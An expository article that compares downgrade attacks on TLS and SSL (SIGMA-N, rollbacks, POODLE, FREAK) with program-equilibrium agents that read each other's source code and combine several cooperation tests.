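# Downgrade attacks in security protocols and AI agents that support several cooperation schemes

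## Background: protocols that negotiate and programs that read each other's code

A downgrade attack makes two parties use a weaker option than the best one they share. The term comes from computer security, and the best-studied cases concern TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. At the start of every TLS connection, the browser and server agree on a protocol version and algorithms. For about two decades, many browsers and servers supported old versions and weak ciphers alongside good ones, and attackers found several ways to make connections use the weak ones.

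A similar arrangement appears in a branch of game theory that studies programs which read each other's source code before they act. Such a program can cooperate with a stranger if the stranger's code passes a test, such as being an exact copy of its own code or being mathematically proven to cooperate in return. Several tests of this kind exist, and a designer who wants an AI agent to cooperate with many others has a reason to include more than one. An agent with several tests might be only as safe as the weakest of them, as was nearly true of TLS and its options for a long time. Whether the comparison holds depends on how each setting works in detail.

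### The TLS handshake

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which the client (usually a browser) and the server choose algorithms, the server proves its identity, and both sides arrive at the same secret keys. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, published in July 2026, is the current standard for TLS 1.3 and replaced the earlier specifications of both TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. Without its optional parts, the handshake runs as follows.

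1. The client sends the list of protocol versions it supports and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named bundle of algorithms for protecting the traffic. The same message contains a fresh random number and the client's half of a key exchange.
2. The server picks one version and one cipher suite from those lists. It sends back its choice, a random number of its own and its half of the key exchange.
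3. Each side combines its own secret number with the half it has received. Both get the same result, and they derive their encryption keys from it.
4. The server sends a certificate, in which an authority that the client trusts vouches that a certain public key belongs to, for instance, a certain web address. It adds a signature that only the owner of that key could have made.
5. Each side sends a short code that it has computed over the transcript, the full record of the messages exchanged so far. A side that receives a code which does not fit its own record breaks off the connection.

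Small numbers can illustrate the key exchange in steps 1 to 3. In the Diffie-Hellman method, both sides know a prime, say 23, and a base, say 5. The client picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder of 5^6 on division by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5^15, which is 19. The client then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither exponent. With a prime this small, he can try every exponent until one fits. The smallest prime that TLS 1.3 provides for this method has 2,048 bits, which makes that search impractical. The method's security therefore depends on the choice of prime, one of the parameters the two sides settle during the handshake.

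Steps 4 and 5 use different tools. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A message authentication code, or MAC, uses one secret key that both sides hold. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. With either tool, a valid result shows that the message arrived unaltered and came from someone who had the key. But the server has its signing key before the connection begins, whereas the MAC key comes from the key exchange during the connection, so an attacker who can break the key exchange quickly enough can also forge the MAC.

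The closing check protects the negotiation. Suppose someone on the network deletes the strong cipher suites from the client's list on its way to the server. The client's transcript then contains the long list and the server's contains the short one, so the two sides compute different tags and the handshake fails. In TLS 1.3, the server's signature also covers the transcript up to that point. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) explains that in TLS 1.2 the signature covered the two random numbers and the server's key-exchange parameters, but not the cipher suite the server had chosen. Agreement on the cipher suite therefore depended on the closing MAC alone.

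Protocols keep weak options mainly for backward compatibility, according to Alashwali and Rasmussen. A server that drops an old version can no longer serve clients that support nothing newer. Its operator notices the lost visitors at once but doesn't see the gain in security until somebody attacks. Many mail servers that support TLS will even send a message unencrypted if the attempt to set up encryption fails for any reason. The old options led to a series of attacks, and the TLS standard has since become stricter. Rescorla's specification forbids negotiating, for any reason, SSL 2.0 or 3.0 (the predecessors of TLS), TLS 1.0 or 1.1, or any cipher with a strength below 112 bits. A server may still use TLS 1.2 with a client that doesn't support a later version.

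### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The programs that read each other's code usually play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. These are the payoffs in Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with Player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
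| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A defector gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated.

In the program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the payoffs for that pair of actions. Every program must halt; one that runs forever could, for example, be counted as defecting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

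DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates, are useful baselines. Neither reads its input. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium in which each player gets 1, so access to source code does not force players to cooperate. However, it creates further equilibria, including some in which both players get 3.

The setting in this literature is idealised because the programs are only a few lines long and each sees exactly the code that the other will run. But in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) have practical cases in mind, including software agents that inspect one another and companies that read each other's bylaws.

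### Five programs that can cooperate

Cooperate with Copies compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 first showed that this yields cooperation. Both players submitting this program is an equilibrium, because a player who faces it gets 3 by submitting the same program, while any other program meets defection and earns at most 1. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that one irrelevant change, such as an extra comment in the code, is enough to make the two versions defect against each other. Both players then get 1 instead of 3, even though their intentions are the same. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the same happens if a different community writes its own slightly different version.

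DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use a fixed formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also be used to state and prove facts about what programs do. No general procedure decides whether a proof exists, so a DUPOC that can run searches only proofs of up to k characters, for some fixed k. The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is very short, and DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough to include that proof. With k = 10, it would find no proof and defect.

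DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the formal system proves only true statements, the opponent then does cooperate, so DUPOC is not exploitable, meaning that no program can defect against it while it cooperates. However, DUPOC can also defect against a program that reliably cooperates, if the program's code is so complicated that no proof of its cooperation fits into k characters.

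CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") tries to prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is weaker than what DUPOC tries to prove, which is that the other program cooperates. CIMCIC is still safe, as Critch and colleagues argue, because when it cooperates, the first half of the conditional is true, so the second half must be true as well.

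*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot. The second condition is meant to make PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which gets it 4 instead of the 3 that DUPOC gets by cooperating.

The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system than the first. DUPOC defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that DUPOC defects requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom. Critch and colleagues left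 open whether a version with a limit on proof length works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports that such a version exists.

The epsilon-grounded Fair Bot does not use proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own source code as the input and copies the action that program returns. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.1, each call has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain, so the chain is ten calls long on average. The last call returns "cooperate" and every call above it copies that answer, so two copies cooperate with certainty.

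The ε slightly benefits defectors. Against the epsilon-grounded Fair Bot, DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. For ε = 0.1 this is 1.3, far below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. The average rises above 3 only if ε is greater than 2/3, which is why Oesterheld states the equilibrium for values up to 2/3. Even so, the epsilon-grounded Fair Bot sometimes cooperates with a program that is certain to defect, which none of the other four programs does.

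### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the limit k is large enough. This is not obvious, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has a line of code that makes the first move. Most people conclude that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks, and around 95% gave that answer after five minutes of discussion.

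The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then the system can also prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this conditional for every statement, although we would like to say that any statement with a proof is true. Critch uses the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, which would be a disaster if the hypothesis were false.

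For ordinary statements, then, the theorem's premise usually can't be established, but the code of the two DUPOCs makes it true. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof short enough to find, each program will find that the other cooperates and will cooperate itself, so P is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, which both programs find, so both cooperate.

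The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself to avoid the circle in which each program waits for the other to finish its search. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, and from these two facts it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so the argument so far is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

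The result depends on which proof the programs search for. Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse of DUPOC, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. By the same theorem, two of these programs find a proof of mutual defection and defect, even though the program seems friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default.

Proof search also works despite far more differences between the programs than a comparison of texts allows, because the argument requires only that each program cooperates once it has a proof that the other will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues, who call the program FairBot, show that two versions in different programming languages still cooperate, and that in many cases even the formal systems may differ. Speed is a more serious obstacle, since searching all texts up to length k takes time that grows exponentially with the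 length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not fix the order of the search, so a program that tries the right proof first stops almost immediately.

### Recognizers and multi-scheme agents

Each of the five programs implements one cooperation scheme, a method by which two programs that can read each other's source code come to cooperate. Each program consists of a test followed by a decision. We call the test a recognizer, which is the part of an agent that reads a counterpart's program and accepts or rejects it under one cooperation scheme. In Cooperate with Copies, the recognizer is a comparison of two texts. In DUPOC it is a search for proofs, and in the epsilon-grounded Fair Bot it is a weighted coin flip followed by a simulation.

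A designer may well want several recognizers in one agent, because a single recognizer can reject programs that are willing to cooperate. Cooperate with Copies rejects the other four programs, though those four can cooperate with one another. DUPOC rejects honest programs that it cannot analyse within its limit. An agent that will meet programs from many designers gets 1 unit instead of 3 each time it and a willing partner defect only because neither recognizes the other.

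A multi-scheme agent is an agent with several recognizers that cooperates if at least one of them accepts. In code:

```
recognizers = [is_copy, proof_of_cooperation, simulation]
def agent(other_source):
    for accepts in recognizers:
        if accepts(other_source):
            return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Because the definition joins the recognizers with "or", a multi-scheme agent cooperates if any one of them accepts, even if all the others reject. PrudentBot also runs two tests, but it requires both to pass, so the second can only make it more selective. If every recognizer halts and none uses chance, the order of a multi-scheme agent's list affects how long the agent takes to decide but not whether it cooperates. In TLS, by contrast, the order of preference helps determine which cipher suite the two sides use.

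Barasz and colleagues described a simple forerunner of such an agent. They wrote that one could fix the exact-copy program by giving it a list of source codes and having it cooperate with any program on the list. They considered this fix brittle because a person has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. They also said the list should contain only programs that would cooperate in return with the new version. A program that cooperated with the old version might not cooperate with the new one, because adding to the list changes the code that the other program reads.

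## What counts as a downgrade attack

In a downgrade attack, interference makes two sides settle on a weaker option than they would have chosen without it. A connection that uses a weak cipher doesn't prove that anyone attacked it, because the server may support nothing better or its operator may have ranked that cipher first. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) turned the comparison with what the two sides would otherwise have chosen into a formal definition.

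### SIGMA-N, a protocol that fails

The paper introduces the problem with a toy protocol called SIGMA-N. It takes SIGMA, an existing key-exchange protocol, and adds a naive way to negotiate the group, meaning the prime and the base for Diffie-Hellman. Two parties, A and B, exchange four messages.

1. A sends a list of the groups it supports.
2. B picks one group from the list and sends its choice together with its half of the key exchange.
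3. A sends its name, its own half, a signature over the chosen group and both halves, and a MAC over its name.
4. B sends its name, a signature over the same group and halves, and a MAC over its name.

Suppose A and B both support a strong group with a 2,048-bit prime and a weak group, which again uses the prime 23 and the base 5. Both prefer the strong group. An intermediary attacker, a third party who can read, alter or drop messages between two honest parties, deletes the strong group from A's list of supported groups. B now sees only the weak group, picks it and sends 19. A supports the weak group too, so it accepts the choice and sends 8. The attacker finds B's exponent, 15, by trial and error and computes the shared secret, 2.

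Every check in the protocol passes. B's signature covers the group that B chose and the two halves, and A received all three unaltered. The attacker changed only A's list, which no signature covers, and the MACs cover only the names. In TLS, an attacker would also have to forge the closing MAC before the handshake ended. In SIGMA-N he doesn't have to forge anything, so he can record the traffic and compute the exponent at any later time.

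To fix this, A signs its list, and B signs both the list it received and its choice. A then notices that B signed a shorter list than A sent.

### The definition

Bhargavan and colleagues call one party's run of the protocol a session, written π. Four of its values matter here.

- π.cfg is the configuration, the set of modes the party supports with its order of preference. The party fixes it before the session starts. It also includes the party's role and the keys it accepts from the other side.
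- π.mode is the mode, the combination of protocol version, algorithms and parameters that the session ends up using.
- π.uid is an identifier that the two sides of one connection should share. In SIGMA-N it is the pair of key-exchange halves, (8, 19) in the example. In TLS it can be the two random numbers from the opening messages.
- π.complete becomes true when the session finishes successfully.

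Two sessions are partners if they have opposite roles and the same identifier.

The definition also uses two functions. Nego takes two configurations and returns the mode the parties should select when no active attacker is present. For A and B above, it returns the strong group. DP, the downgrade-protection predicate, takes two configurations and returns true if the party with the first can expect protection when its partner has the second, and false otherwise. DP need not be symmetric, because a protocol may protect the client in some pairing without protecting the server.

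A session π counts as downgraded if some session π′ exists such that all of these hold:

```
π.complete = true
π′ is a partner of π
DP(π.cfg, π′.cfg) = true
π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg)
```

(Nego always takes the configuration of the party that opened the connection first, so the order in the last line switches if π belongs to the responder.)

The attacker's advantage is the probability that at least one session is downgraded by the time he stops. A protocol is downgrade secure for a given DP if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage. In SIGMA-N, the attacker can always force a downgrade by deleting the strong group from A's list, so his advantage is 1 if DP includes this pair of configurations. After the repair, he would have to forge a signature, and if his chance of doing that is one in 2^100, his advantage is about the same.

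If DP is false for every pair, any protocol is downgrade secure, so the strength of a security claim depends on its DP. For SIGMA-N, DP can hold only for pairs that have at most one group in common, and these pairs have nothing to negotiate. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, does far better when the client authenticates with a public key, because both sides then sign all the messages that determine the mode. A party is protected whatever its partner's configuration, provided that it insists on authentication, accepts only keys that belong to honest peers and allows only strong signature algorithms. A TLS 1.2 client does not get this protection when the server supports weak Diffie-Hellman groups, however carefully the client is configured. In *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, a talk on the joint work, Kohlweiss says that clients and servers can connect with everyone,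 but they get the mode they want only when DP holds.

Bhargavan and colleagues point out that no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from moving two parties to an entirely insecure mode if both have enabled it. A weak cipher alone is tolerable, even if both parties support it, as long as strong signatures protect the negotiation. But if the signatures are worthless too, the attacker can forge whatever message would have exposed the attack.

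The same paper proves that, where downgrade protection holds, a weak mode that both sides have switched on does no harm to authentication if their configurations would never select it on their own. The attacker's chance of breaking authentication is then at most the sum of his chances of getting a session to complete without a partner, downgrading a session, and breaking authentication in a mode that ought to provide it. If each is at most one in a billion, the total is at most three in a billion, with nothing added for the weak mode.

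Nego may also return a set of equally acceptable modes. An attacker can then influence which of them the parties use without this counting as a downgrade, as long as both parties end up with the same one. Under this version of the definition, SIGMA-N becomes downgrade secure if A and B accept only honest keys and are content with any group they both support. Similarly, pushing a multi-scheme agent from one recognizer to another is a downgrade only if its designer prefers the first.

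### Weak connections that are not downgrades

Several events can look like downgrades without meeting the definition. In this table, A and B run SIGMA-N and prefer the strong group wherever they support it.

| A supports | B supports | What the attacker does | Group in use | Downgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong, weak | strong, weak | nothing | strong | no |
| strong, weak | strong, weak | deletes the strong group from A's list | weak | yes |
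| strong, weak | weak | listens and breaks the weak key exchange | weak | no |
| weak | weak | listens and breaks the weak key exchange | weak | no |
| strong, weak | strong, weak | drops every message | none | no |

In the third row, B is a legacy counterpart, an honest party that supports only an old or weak option. The attacker reads everything, as in the second row, but Nego returns the weak group and the parties use it. A can't tell these two cases apart, because in both it sends two groups, receives the weak one back and sees a valid signature. So a protocol that still serves legacy counterparts can't treat a weak answer as proof of an attack, and needs evidence of what B received.

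The fourth row involves no negotiation, so protecting negotiation better would not help. The only fix is to stop using the weak group.

The last row is a denial of service. *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0* (Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern, 1998) describes this as a weakness inherent in SSL's design, since an intruder can make a handshake fail by sending either side an arbitrary message. Blocking becomes more serious if a party responds to failure by retrying with a weaker option, which is called fallback. *Modelling ciphersuite and version negotiation in the TLS protocol* (Dowling and Stebila, 2015) describes a client and a server that both support TLS 1.2. The attacker answers the client's attempts with error messages until the client offers TLS 1.0, then lets the connection through. Each retry starts a new transcript, so the final check finds nothing wrong. This is a downgrade by the definition,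 although the attacker altered no list.

Nego depends on preferences, which need not follow strength. Dowling and Stebila, who gave an earlier formal definition, model the choice of cipher suite as the first entry on the server's list that also appears on the client's. If the client's list is X, Y, Z and the server's is Z, Y, the correct result is Z. If Z is the weakest of the three, the server's operator has made a mistake, but choosing Z is still not the result of an attack. An attacker who made the two use Y would satisfy the formal definition of a downgrade even if Y were stronger, because the fourth condition requires only that the mode differ from the prescribed one.

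### The rollback attacks on SSL 2.0 and SSL 3.0

SSL 2.0 fails the definition as plainly as SIGMA-N. The two sides exchange their lists of cipher suites in the clear and never check afterwards that they arrived intact. *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1997) describes the resulting cipher-suite rollback attack, in which the attacker edits the lists so that the two sides settle on a weaker cipher than they would otherwise have chosen.

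Suppose both sides support a cipher with a 128-bit key and an export-grade one with a 40-bit key, a length that US export rules permitted at the time. A machine that tests a billion keys per second can try all the 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes, but would need about 10^22 years to try all the 128-bit keys. Nego returns the 128-bit cipher, but both sessions complete with the 40-bit one, and the attacker succeeds every time. Wagner and Schneier concluded that under active attack SSL 2.0 offered only "least common denominator" security. The protocol was still permitted until *Prohibiting SSL 2.0* (Turner and Polk, 2011) banned it, partly because its handshake was unprotected.

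SSL 3.0 added the closing MAC over the handshake messages, but servers that supported SSL 3.0 were likely to keep accepting SSL 2.0 for a while, which made a version rollback possible. The attacker rewrites the client's opening message to look like an SSL 2.0 message. The server answers in SSL 2.0, which has no check on the negotiation, so the two sides never use the SSL 3.0 MAC that would have exposed the attacker.

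Someone who analysed only SSL 3.0 could miss this attack, because the analysis would leave out SSL 2.0. The configurations have to cover everything the software will accept, including older protocols. This is hard to do in full. Even Bhargavan and colleagues prove their positive results for one family of modes at a time, and they acknowledge that some of the attacks they report cross from one family to another.

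Paul Kocher, one of the designers of SSL 3.0, found a way to detect the version rollback. In SSL 2.0, the client encrypts a secret for the server with RSA, a public-key method, and fills the unused space with random padding. A client that also supports SSL 3.0 uses a fixed pattern as the padding instead. If a server that supports SSL 3.0 finds this pattern in an SSL 2.0 connection, it refuses the connection, because the pattern shows that both sides could have used SSL 3.0. Wagner and Schneier note that this works only because SSL 2.0 has no key-exchange method other than RSA. They also suspected problems when a client resumes an earlier session.

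Mitchell and colleagues confirmed the suspicion with a program that tries every possible sequence of actions by an attacker and a small number of honest parties. Their largest run, with two clients and one server, explored 193,000 states in just under eight hours. A client that resumes a session sends no new secret and therefore no padding, so the rollback to SSL 2.0 goes unnoticed. One of their criteria, which anticipates Nego, counts an attack as successful if an SSL 3.0 client and an SSL 3.0 server end up communicating in SSL 2.0. Yet they concede that the draft standard implicitly allowed a session to begin under one version and resume under the other, so the draft permitted this result. Whether something is a downgrade thus depends on someone having stated what the right outcome was.

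Wagner and Schneier found another rollback in SSL 3.0 that doesn't need a weak option. As in TLS 1.2, the server's signature doesn't cover the choice of key-exchange method, so an attacker can edit the opening messages to make the server use Diffie-Hellman while the client expects RSA. Suppose the server signs the prime 23 and the base 5. The client reads 23 as an RSA modulus and 5 as an RSA exponent, and it encrypts its secret, say 7, as the remainder when 7^5 is divided by 23, which is 17.

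A real RSA modulus is the product of two secret primes, and decryption requires knowing them. When the modulus is itself prime, anyone can decrypt. Here the attacker raises 17 to the power 9 modulo 23 and recovers 7. (The exponent is 9 because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves the remainder 1 on division by 22, one less than the prime.) He can now forge the closing MACs to both sides. The connection is broken even if Diffie-Hellman and RSA are each sound with the parameters in use, because the two sides disagree about which one they are using. A negotiated protocol can therefore be weaker than its weakest option.

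TLS kept the closing MAC. Dowling and Stebila proved in 2015 that TLS negotiates cipher suites securely, while Bhargavan and colleagues concluded a year later that versions up to TLS 1.2 are not downgrade secure in general. Both results hold because they define security differently. The 2015 theorem equates the attacker's chance of wrongly steering the parties to a given cipher suite with his chance of breaking authentication in that suite. That chance is negligible for a strong suite, but the theorem does not rule out an attacker who always steers the parties to a suite he can always break. It also assumes a separate long-term key for each suite, and Dowling and Stebila knew of no web server software that allowed this. The later definition is more useful for judging a party that keeps weak options, because it tests whether the negotiation still works when some of the modes are broken.

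### Fifteen attacks, sorted

Alashwali and Rasmussen collected fifteen published downgrade attacks on TLS and on applications that use it, covering versions from SSL 2.0 to a draft of TLS 1.3, and sorted them by four properties.

| Property | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Element | What does the attacker downgrade? | an algorithm, the protocol version, or the whole TLS layer |
| Vulnerability | What flaw lets him do it? | a faulty implementation, the protocol's design, or the trust model around it |
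| Method | What does he do to the messages? | modifies, drops or injects them |
| Damage | What is the result? | broken security or weakened security |

The SSL 2.0 cipher-suite rollback, for example, targets an algorithm, exploits a design flaw, works by modifying messages and breaks security. The version rollback differs only in that it targets the protocol version. The DROWN attack exploits a flaw in the trust model, where a server shares its RSA key with another server that still runs SSL 2.0.

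Thirteen of the fifteen attacks break security outright. That figure is somewhat uncertain because nine of the fifteen had no working implementation, and Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly made worst-case assumptions to classify those. In one of the two exceptions, the attacker drops a message so that the connection loses forward secrecy, which protects old traffic if the server's long-term key is later stolen. In the other, which affected a draft of TLS 1.3, the attacker injects a request to start again and moves the two sides to a less preferred group that nobody knows how to break. Neither attack lets the attacker read anything immediately, but both are still downgrades under the formal definition, which compares modes regardless of harm.

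The taxonomy is also wider than the definition because it includes attacks that prevent encryption altogether. Many mail servers begin a conversation unencrypted and switch to TLS on a command, and an attacker who corrupts the command keeps the whole conversation unencrypted. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite evidence of this from more than 41,000 mail servers. No TLS session completes in such a case, so a definition about completed key exchanges does not apply unless "no encryption" counts as a mode and Nego is extended to cover it. That extension seems natural, because the mail servers had a better option in common and interference kept them from using it.

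Both papers assume that the two endpoints are honest and the attacker sits between them. Alashwali and Rasmussen's attacker can read, alter, drop and inject messages and can break weak cryptography. The attacker in the formal definition controls all the traffic, but a downgrade requires a partner session that follows the protocol and provides a true configuration for comparison. A dishonest B can claim to support only the weak group. A then has no honest partner, so by this definition its session has not been downgraded.

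## Four attacks that forced peers onto weak options

Researchers published the POODLE, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN attacks on TLS between 2014 and 2016. Every handshake these attacks targeted ended with a MAC over the transcript, which SSL 3.0 had introduced to prevent rollbacks. In POODLE and one form of DROWN, the MAC is correct because nobody has altered the handshake. In the other cases, the attacker alters the handshake but learns the MAC key in time to forge the MAC.

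### POODLE: retrying until SSL 3.0

*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed how someone on the network could steal the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website. The attack needs a browser and a server that both still support SSL 3.0, although they would normally use TLS.

When a server answers a client's offer with an older version, the closing MAC protects that choice. But some servers had bugs that made the handshake fail when a client offered a newer version. To reach these servers, many browsers used fallback, which Möller and colleagues call the "downgrade dance". A browser can't tell whether a buggy server, a bad connection or an attacker caused the failure, so an attacker can proceed like this:

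1. The browser offers TLS 1.2. The attacker drops the message.
2. The browser tries TLS 1.1 and then TLS 1.0. The attacker drops these messages too.
3. The browser offers SSL 3.0. The attacker lets this message through, along with the rest of the handshake.
4. The server sees a client whose best version appears to be SSL 3.0, so it answers in SSL 3.0. Both closing MACs are correct.

As in Dowling and Stebila's example, the closing MAC covers only the last attempt. POODLE succeeded because the browser's fallback to an older version happened outside the negotiation that the MAC protects. If the browser never retries with an older version, the MAC protects the choice of version and the attack fails, even if both sides support SSL 3.0.

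Once the connection uses SSL 3.0, no choice of cipher makes it secure. The stream cipher RC4 produces output with known statistical biases. The other options are block ciphers in cipher-block chaining (CBC) mode, which SSL 3.0 implements with a padding flaw.

A block cipher encrypts data in pieces of fixed size, for example 16 bytes. In CBC, the sender first combines each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext by XOR, a bitwise operation that cancels itself out when applied twice. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the ciphertext blocks and D is decryption with the connection's key, the recipient recovers plaintext block i as

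```
P_i = D(C_i) XOR C_(i-1)
```

Messages seldom fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. The final byte gives the number of padding bytes before it. SSL 3.0 allows those earlier padding bytes to have any value, and its MAC doesn't cover the padding. So if the padding fills a whole 16-byte block, the recipient checks only that the block's last byte is 15.

The attacker gets the victim's browser to load a page with a script that sends many requests to the target website, and the browser attaches the cookie to each one. The script can't read the cookie, but it controls where the cookie falls within the blocks by setting the path and body of each request. It positions the cookie so that its first unknown byte is the last byte of an earlier block, Cᵢ, and makes the padding fill the last block, Cₙ. The attacker then intercepts the request on the network, overwrites Cₙ with a copy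 of Cᵢ, and forwards the request.

The server decrypts the final block as D(Cᵢ) XOR Cₙ₋₁. If the last byte of the result is 15, the server discards the block as padding, finds the rest of the message intact and accepts it. With any other value, it removes the wrong number of bytes, and the MAC check almost certainly fails. A byte has 256 possible values, and the ciphertext changes unpredictably with each request, so each attempt has a one in 256 chance of success. The attacker needs 256 requests per byte on average, with about a 63% chance of success within the first 256 and about 98% within 1,000.

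When the server accepts, the attacker knows every term but one in the equation for the last byte:

```
last byte of P_i = 15 XOR last byte of C_(n-1) XOR last byte of C_(i-1)
```

If the two ciphertext bytes are 90 and 52, the result is 97, the code for the letter "a". The script then shortens the path by one character and lengthens the body by one, which moves the next cookie byte into position. A 20-character cookie takes about 5,120 requests. The attacker also needs to know the padding length, which he can find with at most 16 extra requests of increasing length.

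### FREAK: a message from the wrong mode

POODLE works only on clients that accept the weak option. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) presented FREAK, which worked even on clients that had stopped offering the weak option.

Before 2000, US export rules led the designers of SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 to include cipher suites with RSA keys of at most 512 bits. Researchers first factored an RSA key of that size in 1999. Browsers later dropped these suites, but their TLS libraries still contained the code, and many servers still accepted the suites.

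The ordinary and export versions of RSA key exchange differ by one message. In ordinary RSA, the client takes the server's long-term public key from the certificate, encrypts a fresh secret with it and sends the result. In export RSA, the server first sends a ServerKeyExchange message containing a temporary key of at most 512 bits, signed with the long-term key. The client then encrypts its secret with the temporary key.

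The attack runs as follows.

1. The client offers ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the offer to export RSA and passes it on.
2. The server chooses export RSA. The attacker changes the answer back to ordinary RSA.
3. The server sends its certificate with a 2,048-bit key, and then a ServerKeyExchange message with a signed 512-bit key. The attacker forwards both unaltered.
4. The client encrypts its secret with the 512-bit key and sends it, followed by its closing MAC.
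5. The attacker factors the 512-bit key, decrypts the secret and derives all the keys of the connection.
6. He sends the client a closing MAC in the server's name. From then on, he can read what the client sends and answer as the server.

Suppose the temporary key has modulus 33 and exponent 3, and the client's secret is 4. The client sends the remainder of 4^3 divided by 33, which is 31. The attacker factors 33 into 3 and 11, then multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20. He next finds a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, which is 7. He then computes the remainder of 31^7 divided by 33 and gets 4, the client's secret.

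Factoring a real 512-bit key took hours on rented Amazon servers, which is too slow for a single handshake. But generating a temporary key takes a lot of computation, so many servers made one and reused it until they restarted, typically for days. An attacker could fetch the key in advance, factor it, and impersonate the server until the key changed.

A correct client would have stopped at step 3, because a server never sends ServerKeyExchange in ordinary RSA. FREAK worked because the client's implementation accepted a message that did not belong to the mode the client had chosen.

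Beurdouche and colleagues explain how such a mistake comes about. A client might support one cipher suite, in which it receives message A and then message B. A programmer adds a second suite with messages C and D, and reuses the existing code by letting the client accept A or C, followed by B or D. The client now handles both suites correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody designed or analysed. An honest server would never send D after A, but an attacker could. The closing MAC should expose the attacker, but it fails to in FREAK because the unexpected message replaces the key that protects the secret from which the client derives the MAC key.

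To find such errors, the researchers wrote a tool that sends a client or server almost correct sequences of messages. It skips a required message, repeats one, or starts in one mode and continues with a message from another. They tested eight libraries, found serious flaws in six and built ten attacks. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) list the results by library in another version of the paper. Java's server code failed 46 of 94 tests, while OpenSSL's client code failed 3 of 83. Yet OpenSSL had the error behind FREAK, so failing few tests was poor evidence of safety.

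The same tests exposed the attack mentioned earlier, which removes a connection's forward secrecy by dropping a message. Some clients that had agreed on temporary Diffie-Hellman keys used the permanent key from the server's certificate if the ServerKeyExchange message never arrived. An attacker who dropped the message could move two parties to a permanent key even if both supported only temporary ones. The closing MACs would then fail to match, but some browsers used False Start, in which the client sends its first data before checking the server's MAC. The attacker could record that data and read it later if he obtained the server's private key.

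FREAK requires a vulnerable client and a server that supports export RSA. When Beurdouche and colleagues disclosed it, vulnerable clients included most mobile browsers and the desktop versions of Chrome, Internet Explorer, Safari and Opera. Internet-wide scans found that more than 25% of HTTPS servers (web servers that use TLS) still supported export RSA.

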